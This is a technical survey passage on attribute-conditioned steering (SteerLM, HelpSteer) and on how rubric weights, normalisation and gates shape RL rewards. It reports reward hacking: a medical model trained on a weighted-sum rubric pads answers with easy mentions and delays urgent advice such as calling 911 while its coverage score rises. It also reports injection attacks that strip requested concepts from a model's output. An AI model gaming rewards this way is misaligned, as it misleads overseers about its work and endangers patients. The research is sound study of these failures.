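In Dong and colleagues' tests, a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total on 80 prompts graded by GPT-4. A 30-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences scored 94.2%, but these two models differed in more than their training method. SteerLM's responses were also longer than ChatGPT-3.5's, averaging 1,906 characters to 1,193, which may have influenced GPT-4's grades. Twelve volunteers also preferred SteerLM, with an estimated win rate of 59% against ChatGPT-3.5, but the uncertainty ranges of SteerLM's and ChatGPT-3.5's ratings overlapped widely.

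The effect of the labels is clearer when the underlying model stays the same. The model scored 79.7% without attribute labels and 96.2% with human ratings as labels. Replacing the human ratings with the predictor's later added 4.6 points, perhaps because the predictor applies one standard where raters differ. Step 4 added only 0.5 points, and HelpSteer left it out.

*HelpSteer* compares the methods more closely by training Llama 2 70B in several ways. SteerLM scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.21 for reinforcement learning and 6.98 for the better of two DPO models. Reinforcement learning also needed five times as much computing power as SteerLM. But only SteerLM was trained on the new HelpSteer ratings. Without those five attributes in its labels, it scored 6.90, slightly below the DPO model trained on Open Assistant. Much of its lead seems to come from the ratings.

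The 2024 comparison in *HelpSteer2* is fairer, because most of the methods used the same attribute reward model. Two of them trained on the weighted sum of its ratings, one with PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) and the other with repeated DPO.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without labels | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
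| DPO on human helpfulness ratings | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Repeated DPO, weighted sum | 8.09 | **0.633** | 29.2 | **42.5** |
| PPO, weighted sum | 8.13 | 0.563 | **33.2** | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | **8.28** | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT-Bench, whose prompts often contain several requirements. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing ten similar responses helps the model learn which small differences matter. However, they also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. On the other three tests, SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly below plain imitation. These results give little reason to choose SteerLM for quality alone, so the main reason to use it is its adjustable levels.

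### Numbers compared with words

A user could also request qualities in ordinary language. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, tested whether numerical labels work as well as verbal ones. They had GPT-3.5 sort a small model's responses into four categories, then trained one version of the model with labels such as "Harmless and very helpful" and a SteerLM-style version with numerical equivalents such as "harmful:0,helpful:2".

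With the verbal labels, the number of harmless and very helpful responses rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by 50%. The numerical version also became less harmful, but partly by refusing to answer or giving irrelevant replies, and its share of helpful responses did not increase. A language model already associates some meaning with "very helpful", but it has to learn the meaning of "helpful:2" from the examples. The experiment does not directly test the original SteerLM, because it used no trained attribute predictor and alternated between sampling and training for 20 rounds.

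*Steerable by Design* (2026) offers more recent evidence for the same conclusion. Castillo, Liu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations that expressed requested concepts. One version received a SteerLM-style list of features and levels, and another received a plain instruction, which had a stronger effect on the responses. The effect in their own model, Mancelle-3B, fell between the two. Mancelle-3B learns during pretraining to read requested features through a separate channel, which the text of the conversation cannot change.

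### Rare and conflicting requests

A user can type any combination of levels, including ones that are rare in the training data. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness almost always rise together, so few responses are rated very helpful but incorrect.

Older methods that put labels before the text had trouble with new combinations of labels. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) tested one of them, CTRL, on dialogue with a requested emotion and a requested type of utterance, such as a question. CTRL produced the right type 43.2% of the time for combinations in its training data and 33.5% for new ones. A method designed to handle new combinations lost less than half a percentage point. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024) found that every existing method it tested did noticeably worse on new combinations. SteerLM probably has the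 same weakness, though these experiments did not include it.

Some combinations of attribute levels are impossible to satisfy. HelpSteer defines correctness to include covering everything the instruction asks for, so a complicated question may have no response with correctness 4 and verbosity 0. The levels don't specify which requirement to relax in that case.

Under SteerLM 2.0's formula, the predictor's probabilities help settle the conflict. Suppose a short response has an 80% chance of matching the requested verbosity and a 10% chance of matching the requested correctness, while a long one has chances of 10% and 60%. If the probabilities multiply and both responses are equally likely to begin with, the short one scores higher, 0.08 to 0.06, even though the user never said that brevity mattered more. If none of the ten sampled responses fits the request, the rescaled weights still add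 up to 1, so training favours whichever comes closest.

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) criticises SteerLM for not guaranteeing that a requested combination of attribute levels is feasible. It instead lets the user choose the relative importance of each attribute, which sets a direction, and trains the model to go as far as it can in that direction. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes a similar approach, with one model that accepts any set of non-negative weights adding up to 1. If every weight is positive, the best response for those weights can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Any choice of weights is therefore a feasible request, but weights are a poor way to ask for a particular length or reading level.

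Even a feasible request can have unwanted effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested ordinary chat models on requests to change particular qualities of a text and found severe side effects on other qualities in every model. Specifying the change on a scale from 1 to 10 helped only a little.

### Who sets the levels

SteerLM users can request toxic or violent text. Dong and colleagues see legitimate uses for this, such as dialogue for game characters and safety testing, but acknowledge the risk of abuse. They suggest letting users control only some attributes, except for users who can show an acceptable reason for controlling the rest. For instance, a developer could fix toxicity at 0 and let users choose the verbosity. The developer also sets the defaults, which probably matter more than the controls if most users never change them.

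Setting a label doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the label and the user's message are both text that the model reads. Castillo and colleagues tested this by inserting text into the user's instruction, intended to remove a requested concept from the response. One attack searched for effective wording, and the other used a model trained to write it.

| Method | Concept score kept after the search | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
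|---|---|---|
| SteerLM-style labels | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Plain instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Mancelle-3B's separate channel | 92% | 2 of 37 |

The separate channel withstood both attacks better than either kind of text label, and neither kind of label was consistently safer than the other. A developer who wants to prevent users from controlling some attributes would therefore do better to set them outside the conversation's text. An attacker who could write directly into the model's internal layers still removed most of Mancelle-3B's steering.

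## Why a stated weight can differ from its effect

An item's effective weight, its actual influence on which responses score higher, depends on its stated weight, the other items, the responses and the grader. In the first ibuprofen rubric, explaining the risk has a weight of 6 and referring the user to a pharmacist or doctor has a weight of 3, but the explanation may not have twice as much influence.

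### Items that repeat each other

Suppose the rubric's writer splits item B into three: the response mentions a pharmacist or doctor, recommends contacting one, and recommends doing so before taking ibuprofen. Each new item keeps B's weight of 3. Response Y meets all three, so its referral now earns 9 points instead of 3, even though nobody decided that referrals should count three times as much. Y now beats X by 10/16 to 6/16, after losing by 4/10 to 6/10 before the split.

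*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, avoids this problem in much the same way as PaperBench, by fixing each category's weight before dividing it among the items. The 129 items range in weight from 0.08% of the total for the file type to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. However, fixing category weights can't correct for overlap between items in different categories.

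Items can also overlap without looking alike. Suppose every response either refers the user to a pharmacist and asks which tablets they take, or does neither. B and C then act as one item worth 4 points, and changing their weights from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 would have no effect. The helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 overlap almost this much.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive a formula that shows how little correlated items can add. They treat each item as a vote on which of two responses is better and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the combined vote is wrong. In the simplest case, m items are equally accurate, have equal weights, and make errors that all have the same correlation ρ. The limit is then the same as for

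m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. If ρ is 0.5, ten items are worth 1.8 independent ones, and twenty are worth only 1.9.

### Items with the same answer for every response

In a weighted sum, an item can't affect the ranking of responses that all pass it or all fail it. Neither X nor Y makes a false claim, so X leads by 0.2 whether item D has a weight of −4 or −40.

Most items fall between this extreme and an even split. If a share p of the responses in a group pass an item, the item on its own would give the unscaled scores a standard deviation of

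weight × √(p(1 − p))

In a group of eight responses, if seven pass an item with a weight of 6, the item's weighted scores have a standard deviation of 6 × 0.33 = 2.0. An item with a weight of 4 that four responses pass has the same standard deviation, 4 × 0.5 = 2.0.

As a model improves, more of its responses pass the same items. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when all the responses in a training group got the same score, it was almost always because they satisfied every item. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells the rubric generator to limit or down-weight items that any reasonably good response will soon pass.

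*RuACT* (2026) includes a comparison method that adjusts weights during training. It multiplies each item's weight by 1 + 4ηp(1 − p), where p is the share of responses in the current group that pass the item and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Items that split the group most evenly get the largest proportional increase. Items that every response passes keep their original weights, so later failures still lower the reward.

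### Items that the grader judges more decisively

The gap between a grader's scores for passing and failing responses may be wide on one item and narrow on another. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an item's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The item's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by its gain.

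Here are invented gains for the second set of ibuprofen weights, with a grader that gives probabilities:

| Item | Stated weight | Score if met | Score if not met | Gain | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Explains the risk | 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| B. Refers the user | 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| C. Asks which tablets | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

With correct yes/no verdicts, Y outscores X by 0.6 to 0.4. With these probabilities, X outscores Y by 0.57 to 0.43, even though the grader gives the correct verdict a probability above 0.5 on every item. Gains can also differ between items when the grader gives yes/no verdicts. If it passes 95% of the responses that meet an item and 40% of those that don't, the gain for that item is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

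Fan and colleagues measured gains on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every item. They used Mistral-7B as the grader and took the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no) as its score. The average gain was 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.3. They calculated the gains within each prompt's group of responses, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

The obvious remedy is to rescale each item's scores so that all the gains are equal. When Fan and colleagues did this with the correct labels, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. They explain the fall by dividing the score gap between two responses into three parts:

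R₁ − R₂ = B + G + E

B is the gap that would remain if every item had the average gain. G comes from the differences in gain, and E comes from the grader's deviations from its usual scores. Equalising the gains removes G but can increase E, because stretching the scores of an item with a small gain also stretches their errors. G can also help rank responses correctly. The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

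Their own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, only limits extreme scores. It pools all the scores in a group of responses, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one and leaves the scores in between unchanged. With medians of −5 and 12, for example, a score of 30 becomes 12 and a score of 8 stays at 8.

The table shows the percentage of groups that Mistral-7B and a stronger grader, Qwen3.6-27B, each ranked entirely correctly. RubricHub-6 has six responses to each prompt, and a model labelled them.

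| Scores | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Probability | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Original | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Clipped | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Yes/no verdicts did badly partly because they produced many ties, which counted as errors. Clipping was best everywhere, but it raised accuracy on individual pairs by less than a point over the original scores. Switching to the stronger grader helped much more.

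The benefit was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 items each. The model's score on WritingBench, which runs from 10 to 100, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the original scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. They did not train a model on yes/no verdicts.

They also report that PointRubric's official importance weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten comparisons and no better in two. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because the "correct" ranking in these tests is based only on how many items each response satisfies, and unequal weights should be expected to produce a different ranking.

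### How GRPO changes the weights

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

Suppose half the responses in one group meet item A, half the responses in another meet item C, and nothing else differs within either group. Under the first weights, the rewards differ by 0.6 in the first group and by 0.1 in the second. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both groups, so C has as much effect as A despite having a sixth of its weight.

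Dividing the total reward by its standard deviation within a group doesn't change the items' relative influence, so items that vary more still contribute more to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately before weighting and adding them. In a group of two responses with two yes/no rewards, standard GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the better response scores higher on one reward or both. GDPO gives ±0.71 for one and ±1.41 for both. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch, which preserves this difference. On a tool-use benchmark, GDPO raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

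Normalising each item separately makes the stated weights control how much each item contributes to the spread of scores, but it also makes the value of passing an item depend on how many responses pass. If four of eight responses pass, the gap between a pass and a failure is 2 points before weighting. If seven pass, the gap is 3. A single wrong verdict in an otherwise unanimous group can therefore have a large effect. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) normalises items individually. It switches off items with too little spread or a reliability below 0.8, and limits each normalised score to between −5 and 5.

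*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) normalises groups of items that concern the same dimension of quality. This prevents a dimension with many heavily weighted items from dominating, but it also gives every dimension the same influence. A developer who deliberately weighted safety more than style would lose that distinction.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, apply separate normalisation to mathematics, with just two components: whether the final answer is correct, and a rubric score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the reasoning. They normalise correctness over the whole group but the rubric score only over the correct responses:

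advantage = normalised correctness + normalised rubric score

Suppose four of eight answers are correct, two with sound reasoning and two with minor flaws. The sound ones get 1 for correctness plus 1 for reasoning, for a total of 2. The flawed ones get 1 − 1 = 0, and the wrong ones get −1. Multiplying correctness by the rubric score and normalising once would instead give 1.5, 0.3 and −0.9. Normalising the two separately puts more emphasis on good reasoning, and it still does so when every answer is correct and correctness alone provides no signal.

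With PAPO, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 46.3% when rewarded only for correct answers and 46.7% with the multiplied reward. With the rubric score alone, the model learned to write long responses that the grader scored highly, and its accuracy fell to 2.4%. Tan and colleagues add the two components "on equal footing without additional weighting", which is still a choice about how much each should count.

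Even with separate normalisation, changing a weight may do little if one reward is much easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly in under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either form of normalisation. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. The model could easily learn to write shorter answers, so even a reduced reward was enough.

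### Weights calculated from the scores

Some methods use the pattern of scores to set the weights. Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), corrects for correlated items. It first improves the rubric by splitting items that more than two of eight sample responses pass, and by removing items that overlap or that favour a weaker model's responses. It then sets

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) 1

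where Σ is the matrix of the items' variances and covariances, and 1 is a list of ones. This is called whitening. It converts the scores into uncorrelated ones with equal spread, weights those equally, and translates the result back into weights for the original items.

Whitening only partly corrects for splitting. For example, if three items have equal spread, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent, whitening gives the correlated items 30% of the weight each and the third 40%. The pair's combined weight falls from 67% to 60%. Even if the two items were almost identical, they would together have 59% of the weight, rather than the 50% that a single item would get.

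Shen and colleagues' method can also penalise two items for agreeing when both are right. Their argument is about correlated errors, but the method estimates Σ from the scores themselves, which may be correlated because both reflect real quality.

They tested three sets of weights on the same improved rubrics. The first two columns below give GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better response, and the last two give trained models' scores on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities.

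| Weights | JudgeBench | PPE | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 68.6 |
| Chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Whitened | **73.3** | **73.7** | **82.8** | **71.1** |

Whitened weights did best throughout, but on JudgeBench, most of the improvement came from the new rubric items. GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and 70.0% when the new items were weighted equally. Weights chosen by a model helped GPT-4o judge responses, but training with them produced slightly worse models than training with equal weights.

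ENCORE, a method for safety rules, gives less weight to rules with widely scattered ratings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, had Llama 3 70B rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten rules. For each rule, they calculated the entropy H of its ratings, which is highest when all the ratings are equally common. The rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore sets

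wₖ ∝ e^(−Hₖ/2)

A rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gets the same rating 90% of the time and one other rating the rest of the time has an entropy of 0.33, so ENCORE gives it about 1.9 times as much weight as the first rule. ENCORE beat equal weights on RewardBench's safety questions.

The correlations are strong, but they come from only ten rules, all about safety. A rule with scattered ratings can still be reliable. For example, a rule that accurately sorted responses into five equally common levels would have the highest possible entropy. A rule that every response passes has zero entropy, so it gets the largest weight but can't affect any ranking. For yes/no items, ENCORE would give more weight to those with lopsided results, whereas the adjustment in RuACT favours even splits. ENCORE tries to identify reliable rules across a dataset,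 while RuACT's adjustment tries to find items the model can still learn from.

Focal Reward also looks for items that the model has yet to learn. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, estimate how fully the current responses satisfy each item, giving more influence to responses with high rewards. If this estimate, P, runs from 0 to 1, the new weight is proportional to

stated weight × (1 − P + ε)²

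where ε is a small constant. This can easily overturn the stated priorities. If item A has a weight of 6 and a P of 0.9, and item C has a weight of 1 and a P of 0.5, C ends up with about four times as much weight as A.

In tests on three models, Focal Reward raised the average score on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights. With the smallest model on general prompts, the pass rate rose from 39.2% to 47.4% on items that had been hard before training and barely changed on easy ones. The responses were also a fifth shorter. The gains seem to require continual updating of the weights. When the researchers froze the first set of adjusted weights, the average on four general benchmarks was 46.0 instead of 48.6, about the same as with equal weights.

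The stated weights made little difference, since starting from equal weights or from weights chosen by GPT-4o led to similar adjusted weights and similar results. This suits a developer with no firm priorities, but a clinic that chose its weights deliberately might not want training to override them. An item may also remain unmet because it is badly worded or impossible to satisfy, and Focal Reward then gives more weight to a flawed item.

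*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) groups items by severity, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and raises the weight of groups that the model fails more often than average. It caps these changes and preserves the order of severity, so a frequently missed minor item can't outweigh an essential one of the same kind. If each severity level starts with twice the weight of the one below, an adjustment can at most double or halve a weight.

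### The same items with different weights

When a method improves both the items and the weights, it is hard to tell which change helped. Qian and colleagues avoided this by keeping every item and verdict fixed. They compared the rubric generator's importance scores with Shen and colleagues' whitened weights and with a hierarchy that combined items within each branch before combining the branches.

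| Aggregation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | **73.2** | 73.0 |
| Hierarchy | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| Whitened weights | 72.2 | **73.3** |
| Hierarchy with whitened weights | 72.5 | 71.3 |

The figures are percentages of response pairs that two graders judged correctly. Neither whitening nor the hierarchy helped consistently, and Qian and colleagues conclude that item design matters more than the method of combining the items.

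Qian and colleagues' result conflicts with Shen and colleagues' less than it seems to. When Shen and colleagues' graders chose between existing responses, whitening beat weights chosen by a model by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, so the conflict on that task is over a small effect. Qian and colleagues also didn't test equal weights, so their results don't show whether the importance scores helped. Their test compared pairs of existing responses and didn't cover training. In training, whitening's lead over weights chosen by a model was larger, at 2.2 and 3.1 points, and Focal Reward's updates made a difference.

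### When equal weights are good enough

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a similar result from psychology. It compares "proper" weighted sums, whose weights best predict some outcome, with "improper" ones, whose weights come from a cruder method such as making them all equal. Both predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than experts' intuition did, and equal weights were "quite robust". One of its examples, retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), is a rule that predicts a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In one set of data, the rule was right about all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones.

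*Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that equal weights predict new cases about as well as weights fitted to old ones, provided that each score has some validity as a predictor and the scores are on comparable scales. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents in the data used to fit them, which equal weights avoid.

The choice of weights matters even less when the items are positively correlated, and more when they are negatively correlated. Suppose one score weights three items with equal spread 6, 3 and 1, and another weights them equally. If the items are independent, the two scores have a correlation of 0.85. This rises to 0.96 if each pair of items has a correlation of 0.5. It falls to 0.67 if each pair has a correlation of −0.3, meaning that a response that meets one item tends to miss another. X and Y conflict in this way, since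 one explains the risk and the other refers the user elsewhere.

Training can make rubric items conflict more often than they did in the original responses. A model might learn to get easy points by writing long, detailed responses whether or not they are accurate, even if detailed responses were more accurate before training. Two sets of weights that ranked the original responses almost identically could then reward quite different behaviour.

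Dawes's results also concern predictions that researchers can check against an outcome, such as a student's later grades, whereas a clinic chooses its weights to reflect its priorities. High average accuracy can hide a bad weight on a rare but serious fault. If one response in a hundred contains a dangerous false claim, the weight on that item barely affects average accuracy but determines how that response ranks.

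## Sums, required items and vetoes

In a weighted sum, passing other items can make up for a serious failure, unless the failed item outweighs all the others combined. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that quite different patterns of passes and failures can therefore earn the same reward.

A gate limits this compensation. Suppose the clinic requires item A, the explanation of the risk, by multiplying the whole sum by A's score. Or suppose it makes item D, a false claim, a veto that cancels everything else:

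| Response | Weighted sum | A required | D a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: meets A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y: meets B and C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Meets A, B and C but makes a false claim | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If A is required, Y scores zero under any weights, so X would still score higher however much the clinic raised the weights on referral and follow-up.

### Why a sum favours easy items

If a model meets item i with probability pᵢ, its average reward under a sum of positive items is

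(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each item has a fixed weight, however hard it is to meet. Suppose a model explains the ibuprofen risk in 10% of its responses, and both refers the user and asks about their tablets in 30%. Explaining the risk in 20% of responses would add 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the average reward. Including both the referral and the question in 90% would add 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and would take little medical knowledge.

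GRPO can make this worse. When none of the eight responses in a group meets A, A's weight has no effect, and training rewards the differences on B and C at full strength. If the model meets A 10% of the time, about 43% of groups will have no response that meets A. A gate would give all eight responses zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group instead of learning to add easy extras.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

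*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether models learn to do this. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical prompts with a weighted sum as the reward, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on example-specific items, which resemble the training items. Appropriateness is the score on physician-consensus items, which were not used in training.

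Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers repeated the training, saving the model at intervals, and found that most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus items. In another case, it didn't advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. Two graders that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 66% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

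The researchers saw the incentive before any training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward, in points out of 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore score higher after dropping its main recommendation if it also mentioned one more condition in passing.

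### Groups of items that must hold together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns credit only if the response satisfies all of it:

Sₖ = product of qᵢ over the items in group k

Wₖ = sum of |wᵢ| over the items in group k

R = (W₁S₁ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

Here qᵢ is 1 if the response has a merit or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise.

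In the ibuprofen rubric, A and D could form a group about explaining the risk accurately, with a weight of 6 + 4 = 10, and B and C a group about follow-up, with a weight of 4. X then scores 10/14 = 0.71 and Y scores 4/14 = 0.29. The complete response with a false claim also scores 0.29, because the claim cancels its credit for the explanation.

The value of an item now depends on the rest of its group, so an isolated item earns little and the last missing one earns a lot. If the model asks about the user's tablets 10% of the time, always adding a referral earns at most 0.1 × 4/14 = 0.03 on average. If it asks 90% of the time, the referral earns up to 0.26.

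In practice, a language model rewrites each group of items as a short paragraph before training, and the grader returns one verdict per paragraph, so no software multiplies the item scores. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the response contains. These clauses cover faults that no original item mentioned. With ProRubric's reward, adding the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points.

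One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 items into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Possible causes | 118 | 51% |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 | 15% |
| Clear communication | 20 | 9% |

The first group fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent. But the groups are added together, so a response that makes this mistake can still earn up to 75% of the total reward from the other three groups. The group for possible causes counts twice as much as the one for recognising the emergency because its items had more total weight.

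### What helped and what didn't

The researchers compared ProRubric with several other ways of training the same model. All the trained results below are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical items tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
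| Original items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Implicit aggregation of the original items recovered nearly 40%, as much as ProRubric did. Scoring each group from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail worked about as well, so the all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. In all the successful versions, no item earns credit on its own.

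Changing the weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical items, gave formatting and duplicate items no weight, and penalised needless tests. Critical items were 13.5% of the list, so if all items had started with equal weight, the critical ones would have ended up with a little under 40% of the total weight. A larger increase might have done more, but no weight can help in groups where every response misses the critical item.

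Length wasn't the main cause either. Halving the length limit made responses 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The model trained on an overall rating also gave much more appropriate responses than the one trained on the sum, though they were almost as long.

A missing item may explain part of the damage, however. The researchers added one item to every rubric, on whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, nearly as much as with regrouping, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. They don't count this as part of their method, because the new item covers almost the same thing as the physicians' items. But the result gives some support to Mahmoud and colleagues, who attribute a similar reversal to gaps in the rubric.

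Qian and colleagues found that aggregation made little difference to the choice between existing responses. A sum may rank those responses acceptably but still be a poor training target, because a model can write new responses that exploit it. An experiment with imitation training fits this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate responses that had each scored best of six on a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. But the model's score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points, whereas with ProRubric it barely fell.

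### Limits of the ProRubric results

ProRubric reduced the damage, but the model still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than before training, and its responses averaged 9,800 characters. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness score was 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric. A penalty for drifting from the original model helped ProRubric more than it helped the sum. With a moderate penalty, the 4B model scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage with ProRubric, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 with the sum.

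Language models did all the grading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts on the consensus items almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it also wrote ProRubric's groups. The size of the effects also depends heavily on the grader. For appropriateness, GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7, the model trained with the weighted sum 14.4, the one trained with ProRubric 20.3, and the one trained with the original items in groups 22.4. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the ProRubric model's medical answers better than the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna judged them worse.

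The harm also varied by subject. On a separate test with four general criteria, training changed appropriateness as follows:

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Many medical items reward a mention, which is easy to add. The science items often require a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers. Grouping the original science items helped little, so the rewritten descriptions seem to matter there. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, so the effect of the subject is hard to separate from that of the rubric's form. A sum can be the better choice when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, which rewards full coverage of a research topic, the weighted sum beat ProRubric by 1.8 points.

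### Gates on the whole score

ProRubric's requirements apply within a group, but a gate can also cover the entire score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu and colleagues label each item essential or additional and compute

R = m_content × m_format × (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ)

Each mask is either 0 or 1. The content mask is 0 if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if at least two essential items get only partial credit. The format mask is 0 if the response gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages. Additional items can therefore raise a response's score only if it does the essential things.

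Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group of responses before applying the gate, so whether a response passes can depend on the others in its group. Suppose the threshold for stretching is 0.8. A response that scores 0.6 on an essential item fails if the group's scores run from 0.5 to 0.9, because its stretched score is 0.25. If they run from 0.1 to 0.9, its stretched score is 0.63 and it gets partial credit.

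Their full method raised the average on 15 image benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on final answers alone. That gain also reflects the rubrics, code checks and stretched scores, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

Benchmarks use gates too. *Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), tests AI agents on professional computer work, and its most common scoring rule is "gate-and-score". For a program that guides a cutting machine, the gate might be that the tool never collides with anything. The benchmark measures how accurate the finished surface would be only if the program passes this gate. A collision scores zero, however good the rest of the work is. Code performs most of these checks, so the gate seldom relies on a language model's judgment.

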